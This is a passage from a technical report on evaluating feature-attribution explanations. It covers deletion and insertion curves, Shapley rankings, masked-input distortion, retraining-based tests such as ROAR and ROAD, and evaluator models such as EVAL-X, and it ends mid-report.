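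*WeightedSHAP* (2022) also finds Shapley rankings suboptimal on a related area-under-the-curve metric, including in an example with 100 features. A one-pass explainer whose output differs slightly from the exact Shapley values could get a better curve by chance, so a better curve isn't evidence that it approximates Shapley values more accurately than the sampler.

### Searching for the best ranking

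To find out how much better any explanation could do, an evaluator can search for the ranking with the best area on each input. Trying every ranking is unnecessary, because the output at each step depends only on which features are present and not on the order in which they arrived. Let best(S) be the largest possible sum of outputs on the way from the empty input to the set S. Then

best(S) = v(S) + the maximum of best(S without i) over the features i in S,

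with best(none) = v(none). In the original three-feature game, best({1, 2}) is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, and best({1, 2, 3}) is 0.9 + 1.3 = 2.2. Subtracting half of the first and last outputs and dividing by 3 gives (2.2 − 0.45)/3 = 0.583, so the Shapley ranking is optimal there. The search needs one model output per subset, or 4,096 for the 12-feature census data. An evaluator who has already computed exact Shapley values has all of these outputs.

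With 196 regions, an exact search is infeasible. A greedy search adds the region that raises the output most at each step, which takes about 19,300 evaluations per image, but it can miss features that work only together. Suppose feature 1 adds 0.1 on its own, and features 2 and 3 add 0.9 only when both are present. A greedy search starts with feature 1 and reaches an insertion area of 0.233, although the ranking 2, 3, 1 has an area of 0.467. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best B partial rankings at each step instead of one. A beam of three finds the better ranking here.

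In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ran a beam search on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Their score amounts to the average height of the insertion curve minus that of the deletion curve, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Score | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 100 partial rankings | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| Greedy search | 0.697 | 0.38 |
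| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | not given |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | not given |

A network that reproduced these SHAP explanations perfectly would have no amortization error, but it would also score 0.578, which is 0.142 below the search. An evaluator should therefore report separate scores for the one-pass explainer, the converged sampler and the search on each input. The difference between the first two is the score lost to amortization. The difference between the sampler and the search comes from using Shapley values for a task they don't optimize.

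Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the best ranking, so the true shortfall may be larger than the measured one. Running several kinds of search and keeping the best result tightens the bound. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) introduces a gradient search, two heuristic searches and a parallel local search, which could be run alongside beam search.

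A search could also exploit quirks of the model, as per-input masks sometimes do. Zhou and Shah checked for this by adding random noise to the ranks, which should quickly erase the advantage of a ranking that relies on a few unusual partial sentences. The search rankings got worse slightly faster than the others on some metrics but stayed ahead on the score they were optimized for, even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks. This is reassuring for one sentiment classifier, but image classifiers have far more features and may be easier to exploit.

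### Explainers trained on the scores that judge them

A one-pass explainer can also be trained directly to produce good curves. The insertion area is the average, over every k, of the model's output when only the top k pixels are kept. Møller and colleagues used this definition to train an explainer called Ra-NEM. For each training image, they picked six values of k at random and rewarded the network for choosing pixels that preserved the predicted class. Selecting the top k pixels gives no useful gradient because each pixel is either kept or dropped, so they added random noise to the scores and computed gradients with a smoothed version of the selection.

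On 1,000 ImageNet images, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus deletion area averaged 0.494 across four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Once trained, Ra-NEM was about 3,000 times faster. It scored highest on three of the classifiers but ranked fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it doesn't check its output against the model for each image.

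Part of Ra-NEM's lead comes from its training objective. A network with the same architecture, trained to find a small sufficient mask, scored 0.423, though it was at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed to rank every pixel. RISE doesn't optimize the curves either, so comparing it with Ra-NEM doesn't show that amortization preserves faithfulness. Testing that would require comparing Ra-NEM with a per-input search that optimizes the same score.

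In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) went further in training toward the metrics. They generated explanations with several existing methods, removed near-duplicates and kept only those that passed a threshold on all ten of their faithfulness metrics, which include deletion and insertion. They then trained a network on the remaining explanations. They also used a second training loss, which favored scores whose sum over a set of features correlates with the change in output when those features are removed. Four of the ten metrics measure this same correlation. They evaluated the network on the same ten metrics and report the highest overall faithfulness of any method they compared, across 12 tasks with images, text and tables.

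This training should produce high scores on those metrics, so high scores are weak evidence that the explanations are more faithful in any broader sense. Guo and colleagues also prove that one set of scores can be optimal on all ten metrics. But the proof assumes that some set of scores achieves the best possible correlation for every collection of feature subsets, and redundancy can make that impossible. In the redundant example, removing feature 3 alone changes the output more than removing feature 2 alone, so feature 3 needs the higher score. But removing features 1 and 2 changes the output more than removing features 1 and 3, which requires feature 2 to have the higher score, so no set of scores can satisfy both requirements.

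The remedy is to judge an explainer on metrics that were not used to train it or to select its training targets. Møller and colleagues measured how much of the image they had to remove, in ranked order, before the predicted class changed. On ResNet-50, the share was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE. This metric was held out, but it sets removed pixels to zero, as Ra-NEM's training sometimes did, and it measures almost the same thing as the deletion area. A better held-out test would also change how features are removed. When Møller and colleagues switched from zeros to blur for the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM's lead over RISE fell from 0.20 to 0.06, even though its training had included blur.

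Zhou and Shah tested their search on four other metrics. It changed the model's decision by removing the fewest words, 25% compared with 28% for LIME and 36% for SHAP, but predicted the effect of removing single words less well than LIME. The random ranking scored best on a metric that measures whether the output rises steadily as words are restored. The evaluator should therefore include a random ranking to catch faulty held-out metrics.

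Planted evidence is harder to optimize for, because the explainer isn't given its location. Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to reviews, inserted words that revealed those labels, and retrained the classifier on the result. When they inserted single words, the search found the planted word every time. When they inserted whole sentences in both classes, it found 67% of the planted words and LIME found 72%, even though the search had a large lead on the target score.

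### Whether better curves help people

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how useful explanations are to people. In their 2026 audit, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was risky. They also rated their confidence in the decision and the clarity of the explanation.

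The table shows four of the versions. An odds ratio above 1 means that clarity was rated higher than for the average explanation, or that confidence was rated higher than with no explanation.

| How removed features are replaced | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
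| From cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| From cases similar on the kept features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Participants found the two versions with the best deletion and insertion areas the least clear. The areas varied a lot between datasets, so this ordering alone is weak evidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore also tested whether an explanation's scores on a case predicted the ratings for that case, controlling for the case's difficulty and the participant's experience. Neither area was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

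No version reliably made participants' decisions more accurate, but several made participants more confident. Analysts could therefore come to rely on a model more without making better decisions.

Clarity and confidence are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so the audit doesn't show that the curves fail to measure faithfulness. It covers only tabular data, and the results may differ for images or text. All eight versions came from one-pass explainers, so they could be compared fairly with each other but not with per-input explanations. To find out whether a 0.03 difference in curve score matters to analysts, an evaluator would have to show them one-pass and converged scores for the same cases and compare their decisions.

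## Why masked inputs distort the scores

Deletion and insertion curves plot a model's output on partly masked inputs, but most models are trained only on whole inputs. When the output falls after a removal, the cause may be the loss of evidence the model was using, an odd response to an input unlike its training data, or both, and the curve shows only the combined effect.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for at least that accuracy, so lost information explains at most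 13 of the 76 points the original classifier lost. Some of the other 63 points may reflect the loss of cues that only the original classifier relied on, but the classifier's unfamiliarity with altered photographs is probably the main cause.

According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), convolutional networks often base their predictions on the arrangement of the missing regions instead of on what remains. In one example (reprinted in the 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*), a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when random regions were missing. A vision transformer either kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one.

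### Scattered masks lower the output faster

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked ImageNet photographs in the order given by six attribution methods, and in random order as a control. At first, the random order lowered the class score faster than Grad-CAM's ranking did. The three methods whose top pixels were scattered across the image always scored better than the three whose top pixels formed solid regions.

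To separate scatter from importance, Wang and Wang masked a random n of the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. With N = 15,000 and n = 7,500, this mask contains on average only half of Grad-CAM's top 7,500 pixels. It still did more damage than masking the top 7,500, which would not happen if only importance mattered. It also did more damage than masking random pixels from the whole image. The effect was largest when about half of the N pixels were masked and disappeared as n approached N. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not vary location, scatter and number of pixels entirely independently.

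A later experiment suggests that scattered masks remove less information than solid ones. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) retrained a classifier on bird photographs with either random pixels or one random rectangle missing. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
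| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing scattered pixels leaves far more usable information, because neighboring pixels show almost the same thing. Lost information therefore probably doesn't explain the fast drop that Wang and Wang found, although the two experiments used different images and models.

### How the distortion biases the measured cost

As before, the cost of one pass is positive when the one-pass explainer scores worse. Suppose a one-pass explainer and a per-input explainer are equally faithful, and each has a deletion area of 0.30 and an insertion area of 0.70 on a model that handles masked inputs well. On an ordinary model, the unfamiliar masked inputs lower the deletion and insertion curves by an average of 0.08 for the per-input explainer, whose maps are scattered, and by 0.03 for the one-pass explainer, whose maps are compact.

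| | Per-input | One-pass | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Amortization does not reduce faithfulness here, but the deletion test makes it look harmful and the insertion test makes it look helpful. The errors cancel in the last row because the model's unfamiliarity with masked inputs lowers each explainer's deletion and insertion curves by the same amount, which may not happen with real models.

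A per-input optimizer can search for masks that exploit the model's odd behavior on masked inputs, lowering the output in a deletion search and raising it in a preservation search. Both effects make the per-input result look better, so both measured costs come out too high. The artifacts that Fong and Vedaldi found in the sky show that this happens with individual masks. For masks with high insertion scores, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) proposes checking whether the score still depends on the internal features behind the original prediction and whether evidence for the class appears even when the image is black. Neither paper measures how much this exploitation adds to the measured cost of amortization, so the direction of the bias is an inference and its size is unknown.

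Samplers average over many masks, which removes some of the distortion. If the distortion depends only on how many features are missing, every exact Shapley value shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. But if it depends on which features are missing, some of it can remain however long the sampler runs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports a deletion area of 0.411 for RISE on a ResNet-50 and 0.354 for a version corrected for unfamiliar inputs, so averaging alone had apparently left some distortion. Short sampling runs also produce noisy, scattered rankings, which should make the deletion cost too high and the insertion cost too low, as in the example.

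FastSHAP's image results showed the reverse pattern. This may be because Jethani and colleagues scored the explanations with a model trained on masked images, including ones with scattered holes. FastSHAP's lead on exclusion might have been smaller if they had used the original classifier and gray patches, but nobody has tested this.

A one-pass explainer uses the same network for every image, so it mostly learns to exploit quirks that recur across images. When it and an optimizer use the same removal rule, both can benefit from recurring quirks, but only the optimizer benefits from quirks specific to one image. If their rules differ, the one whose rule matches the test has an advantage.

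Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured that advantage for per-input Shapley values in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They computed the values for 25 regions per image under four removal rules and tested each set under all four. Their score is essentially the insertion area minus the deletion area. The table shows how much lower a set of values scored than the set whose removal rule matched the test.

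| Fill used in the test | Explained with mean color | Explained with parts of other images | Explained with a color from the same image | Explained with simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean color | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Parts of other images | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| A color from the same image | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

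These losses reach 0.07 without any amortization, which is comparable in size to the faithfulness costs of −0.12 to 0.08 in the FastSHAP comparison under matched rules. Testing a one-pass explainer under its own training rule against a sampler that used a different rule could therefore hide a real faithfulness cost. Blücher and colleagues found it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values beat every other method they tested. That result helps when comparing very different methods, but not when trying to detect a difference of 0.03.

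### What each replacement removes and what it leaks

Wang and Wang note that there is no theoretical basis for assuming that any replacement for a masked input carries no information. The common choices for images fail in different ways.

| Replacement | What it removes | What can leak | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant color | All detail in the region | The exact shape of the mask | The model reacts to the patches |
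| Blur | Fine detail and texture | Colors, large shapes and often the mask's outline | Evidence in color or layout stays |
| Noisy linear imputation | Detail that nearby pixels don't predict | Whatever nearby pixels do predict | Isolated missing pixels largely return |
| Generative inpainting | The original content | Anything the generator can infer from the rest | The generator restores the object or adds another |

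*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that masking each image segment with its own average color hides less from the model than masking all segments with one color. The difference grows as the segments get smaller.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, introduced noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors:

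pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbors) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbors).

The equations for adjacent missing pixels depend on each other, so the method solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a model cannot learn to recognize the exact averages. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, consider the method unsuitable when very few pixels remain. This is a problem at the start of an insertion curve, when few pixels have been inserted.

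Generative models produce more realistic fills. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the top-ranked regions as the classifier's second most likely class. If the explanation found the right regions, the prediction should move toward that class. The method works on patches of 16 pixels and removes 10% to 50% of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. It also needs classes the generator can draw, which excludes many fine-grained ones.

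Synthetic images need no fill. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of artificial birds from which an evaluator can remove whole body parts.

For text, a masked input's realism may matter less than whether the model has processed similar inputs before. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal, compared five ways of removing random words. Accuracy fell least when the words were hidden from the model's attention or replaced with a mask token, which the underlying language models had processed in pretraining. Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower when the gaps were filled with likely words from a language model, perhaps because those words introduced evidence for other classes.

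### Separating the ranking test from the removal rule

Blücher and colleagues grade a removal rule by removing regions in random order and averaging the probability of the original class. This average, the random baseline, depended most on the fill, and less on the number of regions, the model and the shape of the regions. Diffusion inpainting consistently scored highest, and on a vision transformer its results closely matched those from leaving the patches out. Two ResNet-50s trained differently had very different baselines with the same mean-color fill, so an evaluator can't judge a fill by its appearance alone.

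A high baseline could mean that the model responds reliably, but it could also mean that the fill has restored the evidence that the mask removed. A fill that restored the image perfectly would get the highest baseline.

The random-removal baseline also limits how much a ranking of regions can improve the score. If random removal already brings the average probability down to 0.2, no ranking can improve on it by more than 0.2 in a deletion test, while removing regions in the reverse order allows an improvement of up to 0.8. Blücher and colleagues ranked attribution methods under 40 removal strategies, combining five fills, four numbers of regions and two models. Removing the most important regions first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. Subtracting the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first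 curve cancels the random baseline. This left seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighboring and low-ranked methods.

This difference is a good main score for comparing one-pass and per-input explainers. The cost measured with it is the sum of the deletion and insertion costs. An evaluator should still report those two costs separately, because costs of 0.10 and −0.10 add up to zero even when both are real.

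### Retraining on masked data

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), from Hooker and colleagues, makes the holes familiar by training a new model on them:

1. Explain every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the modified training images and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
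5. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

Removing the features that a good explanation ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues tested this measure on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left. On photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, while two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

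The procedure takes a lot of compute because it requires 25 training runs per explainer and dataset, and the explainer must also process the whole training set. For ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, KernelSHAP at its default 2,440 samples would need about three billion model evaluations, while a one-pass explainer needs one pass per image.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that ROAR measures which features are informative in the data, not which ones the explained model uses. In the earlier example with two identical columns, a faithful explanation gives the top rank to the column the model uses. When ROAR removes that column and retrains the model, the retrained model can use the copy, so accuracy stays the same and the faithful explanation gets a poor score. Gevaert and colleagues avoid retraining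 and remove at most 15% of the pixels, which limits how unfamiliar the masked images are to the model but ignores the rest of the ranking.

Smooth maps also score better under retraining. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps with a filter that used neither the model nor the image, so it could not add information about the model, but scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. If one-pass maps are smoother than sampled ones, as FastSHAP's appear to be, ROAR would underestimate the faithfulness lost through amortization. This is an inference, because the experiment did not include one-pass explainers.

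### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Rong and colleagues identified a further flaw in ROAR. Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the image after the fill. I(x′; C) is the mutual information between x′ and C, or how many bits x′ reveals about the class. It largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be, and it splits into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

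The first term, the feature information, is what the filled image reveals to someone who already knows the mask, and it is what the test should measure. The second, the mask information, is what the mask reveals on its own. The third, called the mitigator, is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image.

Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. With both sides equally likely, the class is worth one bit. A good explanation marks the object, so the deletion test removes it and leaves only background. If the fill is solid gray, the position of the gray patch still gives away the answer:

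- **Feature information:** 0 bits, because the background adds nothing once the mask is known.
- **Mask information:** 1 bit, because the mask is on the object's side.
- **Mitigator:** 0 bits, because the filled image already shows the mask.

The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so a retrained classifier can still be right every time. ROAR would then score the explanation as if it had missed the object. If the fill blended perfectly into the background, the image would no longer show where the mask was. The mitigator would then be 1 bit and the total 0, so accuracy would correctly fall to chance.

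On real images, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. On CIFAR-10, a classifier given only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. One-pass explainers that train together with a predictor can exploit the same leak.

Noisy linear imputation hides the mask better than a constant fill. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a constant and 0.61 when they were filled by linear imputation. With imputation, rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting method Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating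 one explainer took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. Smooth maps still tend to score better, since blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

### Whether odd behavior is still the model's behavior

One could object that none of this is distortion, because if replacing a feature changes the output, the replacement caused the change, however unusual the input. A model that handled such inputs more sensibly would be a different model. Hase and colleagues accept this as an answer to the usual complaint about unfamiliar inputs, but argue that the explanations still mislead people.

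People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues describe a language model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. An evaluator explains its judgments by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output when its input is just the mask token, but the fine-tuning data never showed what that output should be. That output depends largely on the initial weights and training settings, so two models that learned the same thing about every word could produce different explanations.

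Whether a model's odd behavior on masked inputs should count toward the score depends on what the explanation is for. It should count for an engineer who wants to know how a camera system will react to mud on the lens, provided that the fill resembles mud. Someone who wants to know which evidence the model learned to use should try to exclude it. An evaluator can check how much of this behavior is arbitrary by training the model several times with different random seeds. If the curve scores vary much more between seeds than the predictions on whole inputs do, the scores are partly due to chance.

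Hase and colleagues address this problem by adding a masked copy of each text to the training data. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points. After this training, a search was also less able to push the model's confidence toward 0 or 1, which suggests that the search had worked partly because the inputs were unfamiliar to the model. But this method requires control over the explained model's training. When that model is already fixed, the alternative is to use a separate evaluator model.

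### Checking the sign under two removal rules

No replacement is neutral, so an evaluator should recompute the cost under at least two:

1. Keep both sets of explanations fixed, averaged over the same regions, and score them with a constant color and with noisy linear imputation. The first reveals the mask and the second restores some of the content, so they tend to fail in different ways.
2. Add a rule that neither explainer used in training or search.
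3. For each rule, report the deletion cost, the insertion cost and their sum, with paired confidence intervals and the random baseline.
4. If the budget allows, retrain the one-pass explainer and rerun the per-input method under each rule. This shows whether the cost of amortization itself depends on the rule.

Suppose the summed cost is 0.06 with a constant color, 0.02 with linear imputation and −0.03 with inpainting, each with an interval of ±0.01. The sign of the cost then depends on the fill method, so the evaluator should report all three results instead of their average. In the earlier comparison of Ra-NEM with RISE on ConvNeXt, replacing zeros with blur did not change the sign, but it removed most of the lead.

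Agreement between two rules is weaker evidence if they share a bias, as ROAR and ROAD do toward smooth maps. The evaluator can test for this bias by blurring both explainers' maps equally and scoring them again. If the faithfulness cost changes sign, the original result depended at least partly on the maps' smoothness.

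## Evaluator models trained on randomly masked data

One way to reduce the distortion from masked inputs is to leave the explained model unchanged and compute the scores with an evaluator model, a second network trained on randomly masked inputs. The scores then depend on what the evaluator model learned, which varies with its training targets and masks.

### Training on labels or on model outputs

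Jethani and colleagues introduced an evaluator model called EVAL-X in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. It learns to predict the true label from whatever features remain:

1. Draw a batch of inputs with their labels.
2. Keep each feature with probability 0.5, independently of the other features and of the input.
3. Replace the removed features with a mask value that never occurs in real data.
4. Adjust the network to raise log q(y | kept features), where q is the probability it gives to the true label y.

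With enough data and capacity, the output becomes the label distribution given the kept features. To see why, take all the training cases that share a mask and the same kept values. The mask is random, so it carries no information about the label, and the labels in this group follow the distribution p(y | kept features). The average score in the group is

Σ p(y) · log q(y) = −(entropy of p) − KL(p, q),

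where the sum runs over the labels. The entropy doesn't depend on the network. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal, so the score peaks at q = p. If 70% of the patients in a group have pneumonia, for example, the score is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. Every mask has a positive probability, so the average over all masks is highest when q equals p for each of them.

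This argument fails when the mask depends on the input. The cases that share a mask are then a selected group, and the network learns the label distribution within that group. ROAR has this weakness because it retrains on masks that the explainer produced.

An evaluator model can also learn from the explained model's outputs instead of labels. In their FastSHAP experiments, Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator model g on the outputs of the explained model f by minimizing KL(f(x), g(x masked)), averaged over inputs and random masks. The same argument gives the optimum g = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which is the explained model's average output given the kept features. This is the conditional value function from the start of the report.

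The two kinds of evaluator model can disagree completely. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if A = 1 and 0.1 otherwise. The explained model learned the wrong feature and outputs 0.8 if B = 1 and 0.2 otherwise.

| Kept feature | Trained on labels | Trained on the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An explanation that highlights A would do well under EVAL-X even though the model ignores A, because an evaluator trained on labels measures how well features predict the truth. Measuring faithfulness requires training the evaluator on the model's outputs instead, so that it measures how well features predict those outputs. This evaluator can still give credit to an unused copy of a column, which is a limitation of the conditional rule.

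Another advantage of training on outputs is that it queries the explained model only on whole inputs. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show that faithfulness scores based on masked inputs can be inflated. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects masked inputs and returns whatever output improves the score. The predictions and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same, but the average drop in confidence after removing the top-ranked tenth of the words rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations. Random explanations scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. The wrapper would have no effect on an evaluator model trained on the classifier's outputs for whole reviews.

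### Explanations that encode the prediction

Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to expose a flaw in methods that train a selector and a predictor jointly, such as L2X. INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, also trains the two together, but it penalizes the number of selected features, whereas L2X fixes that number. In both methods, the selector can classify the input by itself and pass the answer to the predictor through the shape of the mask, a flaw called encoding.

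Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution to the training objective selects at most one feature per input. Their lemma assumes that the input determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with each selected feature.

The proof counts the masks that keep at most one feature. With D features there are 1 + D of them, so a selector can assign a different mask to each class. The predictor only has to learn which mask goes with which class, and the penalty rules out masks that keep more features. A digit image has 784 pixels, which gives 785 such masks for only ten digits. If the label is uncertain, the spare masks can represent different probability distributions over the digits, so the choice of a single pixel could also encode the selector's confidence.

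The table shows results on MNIST. BASE-X is a joint method that Jethani and colleagues built as a control for REAL-X, their proposed fix.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A classifier using all the pixels was 97.8% accurate. L2X nearly matched it with one pixel per image, but under EVAL-X its accuracy fell to about that of always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. BASE-X used few or no pixels to signal certain digits, such as 1 and 7.

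The size of L2X's drop partly reflects how Jethani and colleagues chose the settings. For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full classifier's. L2X could have used up to 200 pixels, but this rule favors encoding whenever encoding works. The result shows that L2X can encode, but gives little information about how it behaves with 50 or 100 pixels.

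REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does. Its selector learns to pick features that raise the predictor's probability for the correct label, with a penalty for each feature picked. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector picks. BASE-X uses the same optimizer and penalty but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The 30-point difference between REAL-X and BASE-X under EVAL-X is good evidence that separate training matters. Fully training the predictor first and then the selector worked about as well as updating both in each step.

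### Features that only select a branch

Joint training can also hide a feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a model predicts mortality in patients with chest pain. Cardiac imaging is informative when the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when the level is normal. If the selector shows the predictor the cardiac image for some patients and the X-ray for others, the predictor can infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal. The explanation then leaves out troponin, even though troponin affects every prediction.

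Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, in which the sign of feature 11 determines which other features produce the label. REAL-X selected feature 11 every time. The joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, although their objective favors never selecting it. They attribute those selections to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to L2X having to select a fixed number of features, which leaves a slot for feature 11.

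On the first dataset, feature 11 mattered for every input, but L2X included it only 24% of the time. L2X's accuracy under EVAL-X was still 68.4%, compared with 68.6% for REAL-X, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would have missed the omission. The difference was clearer in the AUROC (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one), which was 0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X.

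On chest X-rays, Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Over 50 images, the average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X, where 1 is best. The joint methods' accuracy under EVAL-X was between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to chance. The rankings and the EVAL-X results both indicate that the joint methods had not selected useful evidence. But the radiologists judged whether a person could make the diagnosis from the selected regions, so their preference for REAL-X is stronger evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

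### Mask sizes missing from training

The proof that EVAL-X learns the right distribution relies on every mask having a positive probability, but in practice most mask sizes never occur in training. If a mask keeps each of 196 image regions with probability 0.5, the number kept has a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of √(196 × 0.25) = 7. Almost all training masks therefore keep between 77 and 119 regions, which is only about a fifth of the range covered by a deletion or insertion curve. A mask that keeps the top 10% of regions is 11 standard deviations below the mean. The whole image is 14 standard deviations above it, so the evaluator model's training data can contain almost nothing close to the whole images that the explained model was trained on.

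The masks keep an average of 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so a mask that keeps only one pixel is 28 standard deviations from the mean. If EVAL-X trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images for 500 epochs, as the explainers did, it would process 30 million masks, and probably none would keep fewer than 300 pixels.

L2X's 11.4% is therefore an extrapolation, and it poorly measures what one pixel reveals. The conclusion that L2X encodes doesn't depend on this figure, because L2X often selected a background pixel that is black for nearly every digit, and such a pixel cannot identify the digit in 96% of images. The ranking of the other three methods is less certain, because EVAL-X's errors may vary with how many pixels each method keeps. REAL-X may also have an advantage, since its predictor and EVAL-X were trained on the same kind of mask and may extrapolate in similar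 ways.

The synthetic results are safer. Eleven features have only 2,048 subsets, so a random mask takes each of them regularly.

FastSHAP's deletion and insertion results are more vulnerable to this problem. Its evaluator model was also trained on subsets of the 196 regions drawn with equal probability, so most of each curve covers mask sizes that were rare in training. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP were scored at the same mask sizes, so some of the error should cancel when the area under one curve is subtracted from the other. The rest may not cancel, because FastSHAP removes regions in compact groups, while random masks of half the regions are almost always scattered. The measured costs of −0.12 to 0.08 could change in size, and possibly in sign, under an evaluator model trained on all mask sizes. The tabular matching budgets are unaffected, since they compare distances to converged Shapley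 values and don't use an evaluator model for scoring.

### Sampling the mask size uniformly

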